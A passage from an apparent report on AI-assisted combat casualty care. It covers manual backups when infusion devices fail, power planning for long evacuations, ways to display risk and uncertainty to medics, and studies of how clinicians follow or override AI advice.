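The medic can supply a rough measurement by feeling for a wrist pulse, since CoTCCC also accepts its return as a sign to stop giving fluid. The pump could give one small dose, sound an alarm and prompt the medic to report whether they can feel a pulse. If they can, the pump would give no more fluid while the medic refits the cuff. If nobody responds, it could continue up to a fixed total. Nobody has tested this, and a wrist pulse is hard to feel in a moving vehicle, but it would give the algorithm some evidence about the casualty.

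### What the medic needs within reach

Besides the reason for the takeover and the amount given, which FDA recommends showing, a display should give the current rate, the last reliable reading with its time, and the life left in the reserve battery. Johnson's PACC-MAN screen keeps the last 30 minutes of readings in view and records the time of every automatic action, which would help a medic see whether the casualty was improving before the fault. None of this helps if the screen is dark, so the medic also needs equipment and records that don't depend on it:

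- a breathing bag with a PEEP valve, which keeps some pressure in the lungs between breaths
- an oxygen regulator with a manual knob
- tubing and a pressure sleeve for giving blood by hand
- a hand-pumped cuff, and a finger clip with its own battery
- a second small pump, with its own battery and a filled syringe of norepinephrine

JSOM's *ATP-P 11th Ed*, a handbook for tactical paramedics, includes the bag and valve and sets an oxygen saturation target of 92%. It also calls for medics to inventory all their resources. Its sequence for supporting breathing starts with rescue breaths, then moves to the bag and then the ventilator, and after a failure the medic follows that sequence in reverse.

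The second pump is useful because norepinephrine is difficult to give without a pump. At the concentration in Pfizer's label, a typical maintenance dose is 0.0625 to 0.125 mL per minute. With tubing that delivers 60 drops per millilitre, that is one drop every 8 to 16 seconds, which is hard to keep steady with a hand clamp in a moving vehicle. Diluting the drug eightfold would give an easier rate of 30 to 60 drops a minute, but the medic would have to do this during the emergency, when a mistake could be dangerous.

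Even planned pump changes can disturb blood pressure. Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults*, studied 411 changes in 50 intensive care patients. Mean pressure fell by at least 20% after 12.4% of manual changes, although a nurse had prepared the new syringe and stayed at the bedside. It fell that much after 5.5% of automatic changes. In another hospital study, *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps*, a change in the drug's concentration was the only independent risk factor for unstable pressure. The spare syringe should therefore contain the same concentration as the one in use.

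The medic can use the paper record to see where to restart care. The Joint Trauma System's *PCC Nursing Care Plan* (2023) has spaces for ventilator settings, drug infusions, fluids, vital signs, urine output, battery and power. A medic could copy the device's settings onto it every 15 minutes and after any large change. Writing the drug, concentration and current dose on tape on the syringe would save time when the screen goes blank.

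### Power for three hours or three days

A device's battery may run out if an evacuation takes longer than planned. The physician quoted by ArmyInform says that evacuations take one, two or even three days on average. CEPA's *Combat Medicine* reports battlefield waits of six to 12 hours, or sometimes several days. The U.S. Army's *Powering the Front* reports that front-line batteries run down quickly and that generators are vulnerable. Medics may also be unable to recharge devices at the next stop. The medical charity MSF reports that strikes on Ukraine's power system severely disrupted its hospitals.

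The table below shows how the battery load grows. It assumes that a ventilator uses 20 watts, a pump 8 and a monitor 7, and that each battery supplies 105 watt-hours after losses from cold and age. All these values are invented.

| Time to surgery | Batteries for all three devices | Batteries for the pump alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 24 hours | 8 | 2 |
| 72 hours | 24 | 6 |

Few medics could carry 24 extra batteries, so they need to know which devices to switch off first. The ventilator uses the most power and can be replaced by a hand-squeezed bag, but at one breath every six seconds somebody would have to squeeze the bag 600 times an hour. The norepinephrine pump uses much less power and is harder to replace by hand. Medics might sensibly keep the pump running throughout and save the ventilator for periods when nobody is free to squeeze the bag.

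### Losing the link and the battery together

Suppose the chest casualty is now getting blood at 20 mL per minute and norepinephrine at 4 micrograms per minute from a two-channel pump. The man with the head injury has a breathing tube and is on a ventilator with extra oxygen. Both devices run from the vehicle's battery pack. The crew see a drone and switch on their own jammer, which cuts the link to the remote physician and at the same time overloads the battery pack, so both devices stop.

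The medic goes first to the man who isn't breathing and connects the bag within 30 seconds. The casualty with metal in one arm can squeeze the bag with his good hand, because with a breathing tube nobody has to hold a mask in place. The medic shows him how and has him count six seconds between breaths.

By then 75 seconds have passed, and the norepinephrine is wearing off. The spare pump already holds a syringe of the same concentration. The medic reads the dose from the tape, connects the line and restarts the drug two and a half minutes after the failure. Without the spare, finding a pump and preparing a syringe could have taken several more minutes.

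The chest casualty's wrist pulse is now very weak. According to Pfizer, the drug takes up to five minutes to reach its full effect, so the medic should not keep raising the dose during that time, or blood pressure could overshoot. The medic checks for trapped air, finds breath sounds on both sides, and squeezes in 100 mL of blood by hand. When the pulse strengthens, they clamp the line and write down the amount and the time.

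Ten minutes after the failure, the driver restores power. Before reconnecting the ventilator, the medic checks its settings against the paper record, because the restart may have reset them to factory values. The two-channel pump stays under manual control until the medic enters the 100 mL it did not record. The jammer is still on and the medic still cannot reach the physician, but a standing protocol covers the norepinephrine, so the medic can continue both treatments without the link.

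## Showing a medic how sure the system is

A medic has to decide how far to rely on the system's estimates. Suppose a tablet shows a 70% chance that a man who lost a foot needs a transfusion. The number alone doesn't show how much data the estimate rests on, whether the blood pressure cuff is working properly, or whether the developers trained the software on casualties like him.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

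People use the word "confidence" for at least four different things:

- The probability of an event is how often it happens in similar cases. If the tablet is right, about 70 of every 100 casualties with these readings need a transfusion and 30 do not.
- Uncertainty about that probability depends on how much evidence supports it. If 7 of 10 similar patients in the past needed blood, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. If 700 of 1,000 did, the range narrows to 67–73%.
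- Signal quality is how well the sensors are measuring the casualty. A slipping cuff can make a stable man look as if he is in shock, however good the model is.
- A warning that the casualty differs from the training data means that the model may have no basis for an estimate. Software trained on adults in car crashes will still produce a number for a child with blast injuries.

A medic would respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty. They can act on a probability, take another measurement to narrow a wide range, or refit a slipping cuff. If the casualty is unlike anyone in the system's training data, they should rely on their own examination. A display that shows only "confidence: 70%" doesn't help the medic choose between these responses.

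### Checking predictions against outcomes

A system is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Researchers check this by grouping past patients by predicted risk and comparing each group's prediction with the share of patients who had the event. *Development and validation of a pre-hospital “Red Flag” alert* did this for a bleeding score in 2,999 civilian patients with blunt injuries. The predictions matched the outcomes adequately except in patients with a predicted risk of 40–50%. Only 32% of those patients had a severe haemorrhage, so a medic who saw "45%" should have read it as about one in three.

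The check needs large groups. If a group held only 25 patients, 8 haemorrhages instead of the expected 11 could easily be chance.

A calibrated model can still be useless for triage. In the mass-casualty records that Lagazzi and colleagues used to test the Field AI Triage algorithm, 19.4% of patients received blood. A model that gave every patient a 19% chance of receiving blood would be well calibrated, but it would not help a medic decide whom to treat first.

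Many studies instead report the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event gets a higher score than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Halving all of a model's probabilities would ruin its calibration but leave its AUC unchanged. Lagazzi's team evaluated their algorithm by AUC, which supports using it to rank casualties but doesn't show that about 70% of casualties given a 70% risk have the event. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, a 2026 review, reports AUCs above 0.9 for several types of bleeding model, though most of the studies had not tested their models on outside data.

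### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a bleeding alert has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it fires for 80% of casualties who are bleeding severely. It also has 80% specificity, meaning that it does not fire for 80% of the others. If 10% of casualties are bleeding severely, then among 1,000 casualties:

- 100 are bleeding severely, and the alert fires for 80 of them.
- 900 are not, and the alert fires for 180 of them.

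The alert fires 260 times and is right 80 times, or 31% of the time. A medic told that it is "80% accurate" could easily believe that each alert is 80% likely to be right. When the alert does not fire, the chance of severe bleeding is 20 in 740, or about 3%.

The Red Flag alert performed similarly in civilian patients, with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Severe haemorrhage was present in 36% of the patients it flagged and absent in 94% of those it did not.

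The same alert would be much more reliable after an ambush in which 40% of casualties were bleeding severely. It would fire correctly for 320 of 1,000 casualties and falsely for 120, so 73% of alerts would be right. A single figure printed on the device would therefore not be accurate in both settings. Instead, the medic could enter roughly how many of the casualties seem badly hurt, and the device could adjust the figure to match.

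### One score, several decisions

Whether a 31% chance of severe bleeding justifies treatment depends on the treatment. Let p be the probability of bleeding, B the benefit of treating someone who is bleeding and H the harm of treating someone who is not. Treatment is worth giving when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

p > H / (H + B)

The table applies this rule to a casualty whose alert has just fired. The harms and benefits are invented. The harm of using scarce blood includes the loss to the next person who needs it.

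| Action | Harm | Benefit | Threshold | At 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the wound and pressure again | 1 | 30 | 3% | Do it |
| Give blood when there is plenty | 1 | 5 | 17% | Do it |
| Give one of the last two units | 4 | 5 | 44% | Hold it and reassess |

An alert that is either on or off has a built-in threshold, which the designer chose without knowing how much blood would be left for transfusion. *The revised Canadian Bleeding (CAN-BLEED) score for risk stratification*, a civilian study, shows how much that choice matters. With a cut-off of 2 points, the score detected 97% of patients who needed a major intervention and correctly excluded 58% of the others. At 5 points, it detected only 54% but correctly excluded 93%. The lower cut-off would suit a decision to examine someone again, and the higher one a decision to use scarce supplies. The score is not suited to use in a vehicle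 because its inputs include a CT scan.

Decision-curve analysis tests a score across a range of thresholds. At each threshold, it calculates a net benefit by counting the patients treated correctly and subtracting the unnecessary treatments, each weighted by H/B. When blood is plentiful, H/B is 0.2, and giving blood at every alert in the example above has a net benefit of 80 − 180 × 0.2 = 44 per 1,000 casualties. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and treating everyone has one of −80. For the last two units, H/B is 0.8 and the net benefit of following the alert is −64, which is worse than giving no blood. *Multi-centric study for development and validation of a CT head rule* applied this method to civilians on blood thinners who had mild head injuries. Using its score to choose whom to scan was slightly better than scanning everyone or nobody.

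### Numbers, ranges, words and colours

A calibrated number lets the medic apply a different threshold to each action, but it takes some thought to use. Verbal labels are quicker to read but vaguer. One emergency physician interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) objected that a "medium risk" label would leave them wondering whether the system was recommending the treatment. Colour bands are the quickest to read, but they exaggerate small differences at their edges and hide large ones within them. If red starts at 40%, casualties at 39% and 41% look different, while those at 41% and 95% look the same.

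A range is most useful when it crosses a threshold. With the thresholds in the table, an estimate of 25–35% leads to the same actions as 31%. An estimate of 10–60% could justify giving the last units of blood or withholding blood even when it is plentiful, so the medic should take another reading first if there is time.

The most informative recent trial of an uncertainty display involved pharmacists. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 of them compare photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with AI. Half of the pharmacists saw plain AI advice, and the other half also saw a histogram of the AI's predicted probabilities. The researchers made the AI wrong 21% of the time. The table shows how often the pharmacists decided correctly:

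| Situation | Alone | Plain advice | With histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The histogram reduced the damage from bad advice and sped up decisions, except when the AI wrongly rejected a drug. Plain advice still gave higher overall accuracy, because most bottles were correct and pharmacists with the histogram rejected more of them. At these rates, pharmacists with plain advice would pass about 2.3 wrong drugs and reject 3.5 right ones per 100 bottles, compared with 1.2 and 5.7 with the histogram. The histogram is better if passing a wrong drug does more than about twice the harm of rejecting a right one, which it usually would. Each group had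 only 15 pharmacists, who each had a single task and a quiet room.

A confidence score can also make clinicians less accurate. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 breast-care clinicians diagnosed ultrasound images with help from an AI that was right 81% of the time. High scores raised their trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, which reduced accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the AI. All participants used the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Even so, showing high confidence is risky unless the developers have checked that those predictions are usually right.

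Trust and speed are poor substitutes for accuracy in these trials. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. When the display included the AI's uncertainty, they took 38.6 seconds per scan instead of 45.2 and rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2. These changes are improvements only if the outlines were accurate enough to justify more trust and a quicker review.

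### Explanations and abstention

Explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When the AI also gave an explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but participants were more confident. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that an AI system whose reasoning could be inspected significantly raised the confidence of 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists, but not their diagnostic accuracy. Senior clinicians put more effort than juniors into checking the system's output, which a medic with four casualties may not have time to do.

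A short reason can still be useful if the medic can check it. A medic who reads "pressure falling for ten minutes" can check the trend on the screen, and one who reads "possible bleeding under the dressing" can check the dressing. A list of the model's most heavily weighted inputs would give them less to check.

The system could also abstain when it has no good basis for an estimate. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that the software always gives an answer and never admits that it doesn't know. But abstaining passes the hardest cases to the medic, so it improves accuracy only if the medic judges those cases better than the system does. Suppose a system is right 85% of the time overall and 60% in the hardest fifth of cases. If it abstains on those and the medic judges 70% of them correctly, the combined accuracy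 rises to 87%. If the medic is right only half the time, it falls to 83%.

The reason the system abstained also matters. A medic can fix the problem behind "No estimate: cuff reading unreliable" in a few seconds, but not the one behind "No estimate: few similar patients."

### Thirty-five trauma providers under time pressure

Mastrianni's team ran one of the few experiments in which clinicians made trauma decisions under a time limit. They recruited 35 doctors and other advanced providers from six US hospital systems and gave them 12 cases based on real injured children. For each case, participants heard a report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed blood and whether the child needed brain surgery. The researchers excluded one participant with technical problems, which left 816 decisions.

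Three cases had no AI support. Three had a display that summarised the findings as they came in, highlighting abnormal values and changes. The other six had the same summary, followed at the end of the report by a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. They told participants that it could make mistakes, but not how often.

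The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). With the summary alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could easily be chance. The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive (1.44 times, 0.96 to 2.14), so the results don't establish the simplest reading, that recommendations help and information alone does not. Neither display slowed people down.

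Another reason for doubt is that participants settled most of their answers before the recommendation appeared. Among these early answers, 64% were correct in the recommendation cases and 55% in the summary-only cases, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Few people changed an answer afterwards, so much of the recommendation's apparent benefit probably came from something else, such as chance or differences between the cases.

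The recommendations themselves changed few decisions. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after a correct recommendation appeared, and switched to a wrong answer only twice after a wrong one. The correctness of the recommendation had no detectable effect on participants' accuracy. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the participant had moved on before it appeared.

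A triage tablet could have the same problem. If it waits for complete data, the medic may already have decided, but an early recommendation rests on less evidence. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that software could show how likely a missing measurement is to change the advice and how long it would take to get. In the vehicle, the medic might use that to decide whether a two-minute ultrasound scan is worth doing before connecting the blood.

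Eighteen participants considered the recommendations and 12 ignored them. Several valued a conflicting recommendation because it made them stop and think, while others worried about legal trouble if they rejected one. Participants were less wary of the summary, which one resident called "pretty objective". A summary can still mislead by emphasising the wrong finding or leaving one out, so the researchers suggest that it also list what nobody has measured yet.

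The participants were hospital providers working online on one simulated child at a time. Medics have less training and more casualties to treat, and might depend more on a recommendation.

### What APPRAISE-HRI's three levels mean

APPRAISE-HRI, an Android app that estimates the risk of haemorrhage, is already available for military use. The FDA cleared it in April 2024, and the U.S. Army's *Vital Signs* describes it as the first AI-enabled software from the Defense Department to get FDA clearance. The app takes heart rate and blood pressure from a monitor and displays a risk level of I, II or III every minute, alongside the readings. According to the clearance summary, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces, the app is for screening casualties and "is not intended to diagnose or direct treatment".

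Haemorrhage is much less likely at level I than in the average trauma patient, about as likely at level II, and much more likely at level III. The Army validated the app on the records of 5,895 adult trauma patients, of whom 543 had haemorrhaged. The likelihood ratio in the table is the share of haemorrhage patients at a level divided by the share of other patients at that level. The last column is calculated by applying these ratios to a group in which 30% of casualties are bleeding.

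| Level | Patients | With haemorrhage | Likelihood ratio | Risk if 30% are bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1,372 | 25 (1.8%) | 0.18 | 7% |
| II | 3,888 | 257 (6.6%) | 0.70 | 23% |
| III | 635 | 261 (41%) | 6.88 | 75% |

Level III is a strong warning, but most patients at that level in the study were not haemorrhaging. Level II is easier to misread because it sounds reassuring, yet it contained 47% of all the patients who had haemorrhaged, almost as many as level III.

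The risk at each level also depends on how common bleeding is in a given setting. If 30% of casualties are bleeding, a casualty at level I has about the same risk as a level II patient in the validation study. A medic who learned the levels from peacetime patients would then underestimate every casualty's risk. The app could avoid this by showing an estimated risk for the current setting beside the level.

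The calculation assumes that the likelihood ratios would stay the same in combat, which is uncertain. Results were consistent across age groups and study sites, but level III was less reliable for confirming haemorrhage in patients with penetrating injuries, mainly because there were few of them. Of the mass-casualty patients in Lagazzi's study, 37% had penetrating injuries, 50% had blast injuries and under 3% had purely blunt injuries.

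*APPRAISE-HRI* (Reifman, 2023) describes how the app's algorithm discards unreliable vital signs before estimating the risk. But the resulting risk level doesn't show how close the casualty is to the next level or how uncertain the estimate is.

Army medics in a usability study interpreted the output correctly and found the app easy to use. This shows that they can read the levels, but it doesn't show that doing so improves triage. A trial of an earlier APPRAISE system, listed by TrialX, was designed to test whether a live display would distract or confuse emergency staff enough to outweigh its benefits. The same question would be worth testing in the vehicle, where each casualty's level can change every minute.

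### PACC-MAN's dashboard

Johnson designed the display for PACC-MAN, the automatic fluid and drug system, so that stressed providers could read it in two seconds. An earlier version showed streams of numbers on a black screen, which only an engineer could follow. The new one is meant to show how the patient is doing, what the algorithm is doing and whether the provider needs to override it. Green, yellow and red zones show the patient's state. The screen also shows the algorithm's reasons for its actions, the 30-minute trend and the one-tap override.

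The dashboard sensibly includes a trend, which lets a medic who has been treating someone else see what they missed, and a reason such as "pressure below target, giving fluid", which lets them challenge the system's decision. But Johnson does not report testing whether the dashboard helps anyone notice a problem sooner or make better overrides. The project's animal studies tested only how well the algorithm treats.

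The colours could make a bleed harder to notice. If the pump keeps blood pressure up by infusing faster, a zone based on that pressure stays green while the casualty gets worse. A medic with red-green colour blindness, or one working by red torchlight, may not be able to tell the zones apart without labels or shapes.

A useful test would put medics in a mock-up with several casualties, giving half the medics the new dashboard and the other half a plain display of readings and flow. In some runs the pressure would stay on target while the flow doubled, and in others nothing would be wrong. The researchers would count missed problems and unnecessary overrides, and time how long each medic took to respond. The response times would help show whether a two-second glance is long enough to spot the rising flow.

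### Warning before the controller runs out

A controller should show how much capacity it has left, because the reading it controls may stay steady until that capacity runs out. Suppose the man with the chest wound starts bleeding again. The pump holds his mean pressure at 65 mmHg by raising the flow from 40 to 80 mL per minute over ten minutes. The pressure will not start to fall until the pump reaches its maximum of 100 mL per minute. If the flow keeps rising at the same rate, that will take five minutes and use another 450 mL of blood, nearly one of the two units left.

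A better display might read "80 of 100 mL/min and rising; maximum in 5 min; blood for 10 min". The medic could use those five minutes to look for the source of the bleeding, ask for a faster evacuation or decide how much blood to keep for the next casualty. This would follow FDA's advice to warn users as a device nears its limits.

The pump's maximum rate is only one limit. The controller may reach the volume that the medic approved, or the casualty may stop responding to fluid while the pump still has capacity, as some pigs did in Snider's experiment. The display could show a weakening response by comparing the effects of recent doses, with a message such as "last 100 mL raised pressure by 2 mmHg, earlier 100 mL by 10".

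The warning must come early enough to be useful without sounding during every ordinary resuscitation. A fixed trigger at 95 mL per minute would give the medic just over a minute in this example, and a trigger at 50 mL per minute would sound whenever a casualty needed a fast transfusion. The pump could instead sound the warning when the predicted time to a limit falls below the time a medic needs to respond. If medics in a mock-up with four casualties take four minutes to respond, the pump should warn them at least four minutes ahead.

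## Following wrong advice and overriding right advice

A medic who reads the display correctly can still follow wrong advice or override right advice. Suppose the tablet recommends blood for the man who lost a foot. Giving it when he doesn't need it wastes one of the last two units, while overruling the tablet when he does need it may send him into shock. Measures that reduce one mistake can increase the other.

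### Three ways to misjudge a machine

Automation bias, or accepting a system's output without checking it, can cause two kinds of error. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. A medic who overlooks a casualty because the tablet didn't list him makes an error of omission.

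Complacency means checking a system too little because it seems reliable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the system is more reliable. A medic who rejects the tablet's advice to give blood because "computers can't do triage" is showing algorithm aversion, but a medic who rejects it because the man's pulse is strong and his dressing is dry is not, even if the advice turns out to be right.

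### The arithmetic of overriding

Advice can be right or wrong, and a medic can follow or override it, which gives four outcomes:

| | Medic follows the advice | Medic overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Right decision | Right answer lost |
| Advice is wrong | Error goes through | Error corrected |

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to give blood now, let a be the share of decisions the system gets right. Let r be the share of its errors that the medic corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the medic wrongly overrides. Compared with following the system every time, the medic changes accuracy by:

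net contribution = (1 − a)r − af

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and the medic catches half of its errors. In 1,000 decisions, the system makes 100 errors and the medic corrects 50. If the medic also overrides 5% of the 900 right answers, 45 become wrong, for a net gain of 5 correct decisions, or 0.5 percentage points. If the medic overrides 10% of them, 90 become wrong, for a net loss of 40, or 4 points, even though the medic still catches half of the errors.

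The break-even value of f is (1 − a)r / a, or 5.6% in this example. If better software raised a to 0.98, the break-even value would fall to about 1%. A medic using more accurate software therefore has to be much more selective about when to overrule it.

In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one. With three triage categories, a medic can reject one wrong category and choose another, so r should count only the software's errors that the medic replaces with the right answer. The formula also assumes that the medic and the software answer the same question. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticises studies of clinical AI for making that assumption, because much of this software retrieves information or forecasts what may happen instead.

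### What the authority to override still protects

The formula counts all errors equally, so a loss of 4 points doesn't mean that designers should remove the override. If each error the medic corrects would have done five times as much harm as each error the medic introduces, the harm prevented at f = 0.10 is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 and the harm added is 0.09. With these values, overriding lowers accuracy but reduces total harm whenever a corrected error would have been more than 1.8 times as harmful as an introduced one.

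An override also protects against conditions that the developers didn't test. If a slipping cuff reduces the tablet's accuracy to 50%, a medic with r = 0.5 and f = 0.10 adds 20 points instead of subtracting 4. If all errors count equally, the gains outweigh the losses only when the tablet is in that state for more than one decision in six. A medic who overrides mainly when they can see a reason to doubt the data would do better.

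Some overrides correct the system's choice of goal rather than its accuracy. A conscious casualty may refuse a treatment, or the medic may need to keep the last unit of blood for someone else. A system may rank a captured enemy last for a reason that the Geneva Conventions forbid. A test that scores only medical accuracy could count these overrides as mistakes.

### When clinicians have the final say

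In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with passages from its sources, and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

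But the published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. Of its 92 errors, the physicians finished with the right answer on 31 (r = 0.34). Of its 644 right answers, they finished with a wrong answer on 67 (f = 0.10). The formula gives the physicians a net contribution of −4.9 percentage points. CORA made the physicians more accurate, but they would have been even more accurate if they had always accepted its answer.

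Other studies show a similar pattern. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises a study of 46,912 real visits to six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai system. Triage nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted in 81.6% of cases, and a model did so in 85.4%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve accuracy.

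These comparisons may underestimate what a medic could add. Chanda's physicians saw only the written question, so they could not feel a wet sleeve or listen to a chest. Predicting admission is also a narrower task than deciding whom to treat, and the Mount Sinai nurses weren't reviewing the model's advice.

An AI triage system in three US emergency departments provides closer evidence. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system recommends one of five urgency levels within seconds and gives its reasons, and that the nurse may choose a different level. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage* quotes a study of real patients in which nurses who often agreed with the system generally outperformed the AI alone, while nurses who seldom agreed always did worse. Both groups had the same authority to override the system, but the nurses who often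 agreed used that authority better. The researchers warn that these nurses may simply have been better clinicians.

### Clinicians given deliberately wrong advice

Because real systems are usually right, researchers often plant errors to see whether clinicians catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

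| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the doctors lost nothing on those, their reasoning scores fell by about 28 points on the flawed ones. Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, since the doctors had more than 12 minutes per case.

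Explanations do not reliably prevent clinicians from following wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In Chanda's study, physicians who judged that a cited source supported a wrong answer abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no supporting source. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the quality of the sources at random, but a medic could plausibly react the same way to a convincing reason on a tablet.

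Experiments with many planted errors exaggerate how often wrong advice would cause harm in ordinary use. In a randomised crossover trial in pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120 (0.2% of all readings), the reader's diagnosis got worse because they adopted the AI's error. However, a medic may be less likely to catch errors when they are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

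### Cadets and a target identification task

The most direct military evidence comes from a May 2025 test of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn's team compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in this comparison group was 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still under way.

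The main analysis covered AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Only about half of these trials had wrong advice, and in those the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it.

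Both groups reportedly rejected right advice in about 45% of trials (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public). Kahn and colleagues say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they analysed 516 cadet trials, almost as many as the roughly 520 easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. The 45% may therefore include many trials in which participants already had the right answer and kept it, so it should not be used as an estimate of f.

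The cadets responded to the information about testing, which is a better sign of calibration. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The public's rates were almost the same in both conditions. West Point's training in AI and military decisions may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish this. The cadets also scored higher in practice (77%, compared with 52% for the public) and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

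There are several reasons why the result may not carry over to triage:

- In the easier rounds, the picture contained everything needed to check the advice. A medic may have to undress or examine a casualty to find the decisive sign.
- An aircraft's identity does not depend on the other aircraft, whereas a casualty's priority depends on who else is hurt and how much blood is left.
- The advice was wrong half the time, which gave participants more reason to doubt it than they would have with a good triage system.
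- Participants had no chance to make errors of omission, because the experiment only tested how they responded to advice.
- The cadets were future officers identifying aircraft in a survey, not enlisted medics treating people.

### Trust among 263 civilians

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), part of DARPA's In the Moment programme, tested 263 civilians with no medical training, recruited online. Participants chose between casualties in written triage scenarios, then saw an artificial decision-maker make the same choice or the opposite one in a similar scenario and rated their trust in it. One group saw explanations for its choices, another could reveal them with a button, and a third had none.

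Participants had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating when the decision-maker had made the same choice they did (p = 0.02). Trust was lower without explanations, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). Neither test of a combined effect was close to significant, so the regression does not support the team's suggestion that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI.

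Like the programme's delegation experiments with medics, the pilot measured trust in choices with no right answer, so it cannot show whether participants trusted the decision-maker when they should have.

### Fatigue, workload, rank and experience

Fatigue and workload matter a great deal in a vehicle with four casualties, but the clinician trials above provide little evidence about either. If automation bias and complacency both depend on attention, a tired or busy medic should catch fewer errors. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while a stays at 0.9 and f at 0.05, the medic's net contribution falls from +0.5 to −2.5 percentage points. Fatigue could also change f in either direction, since an exhausted medic might accept all advice or dismiss the tablet as a distraction.

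Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated mammograms correctly:

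| Experience | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

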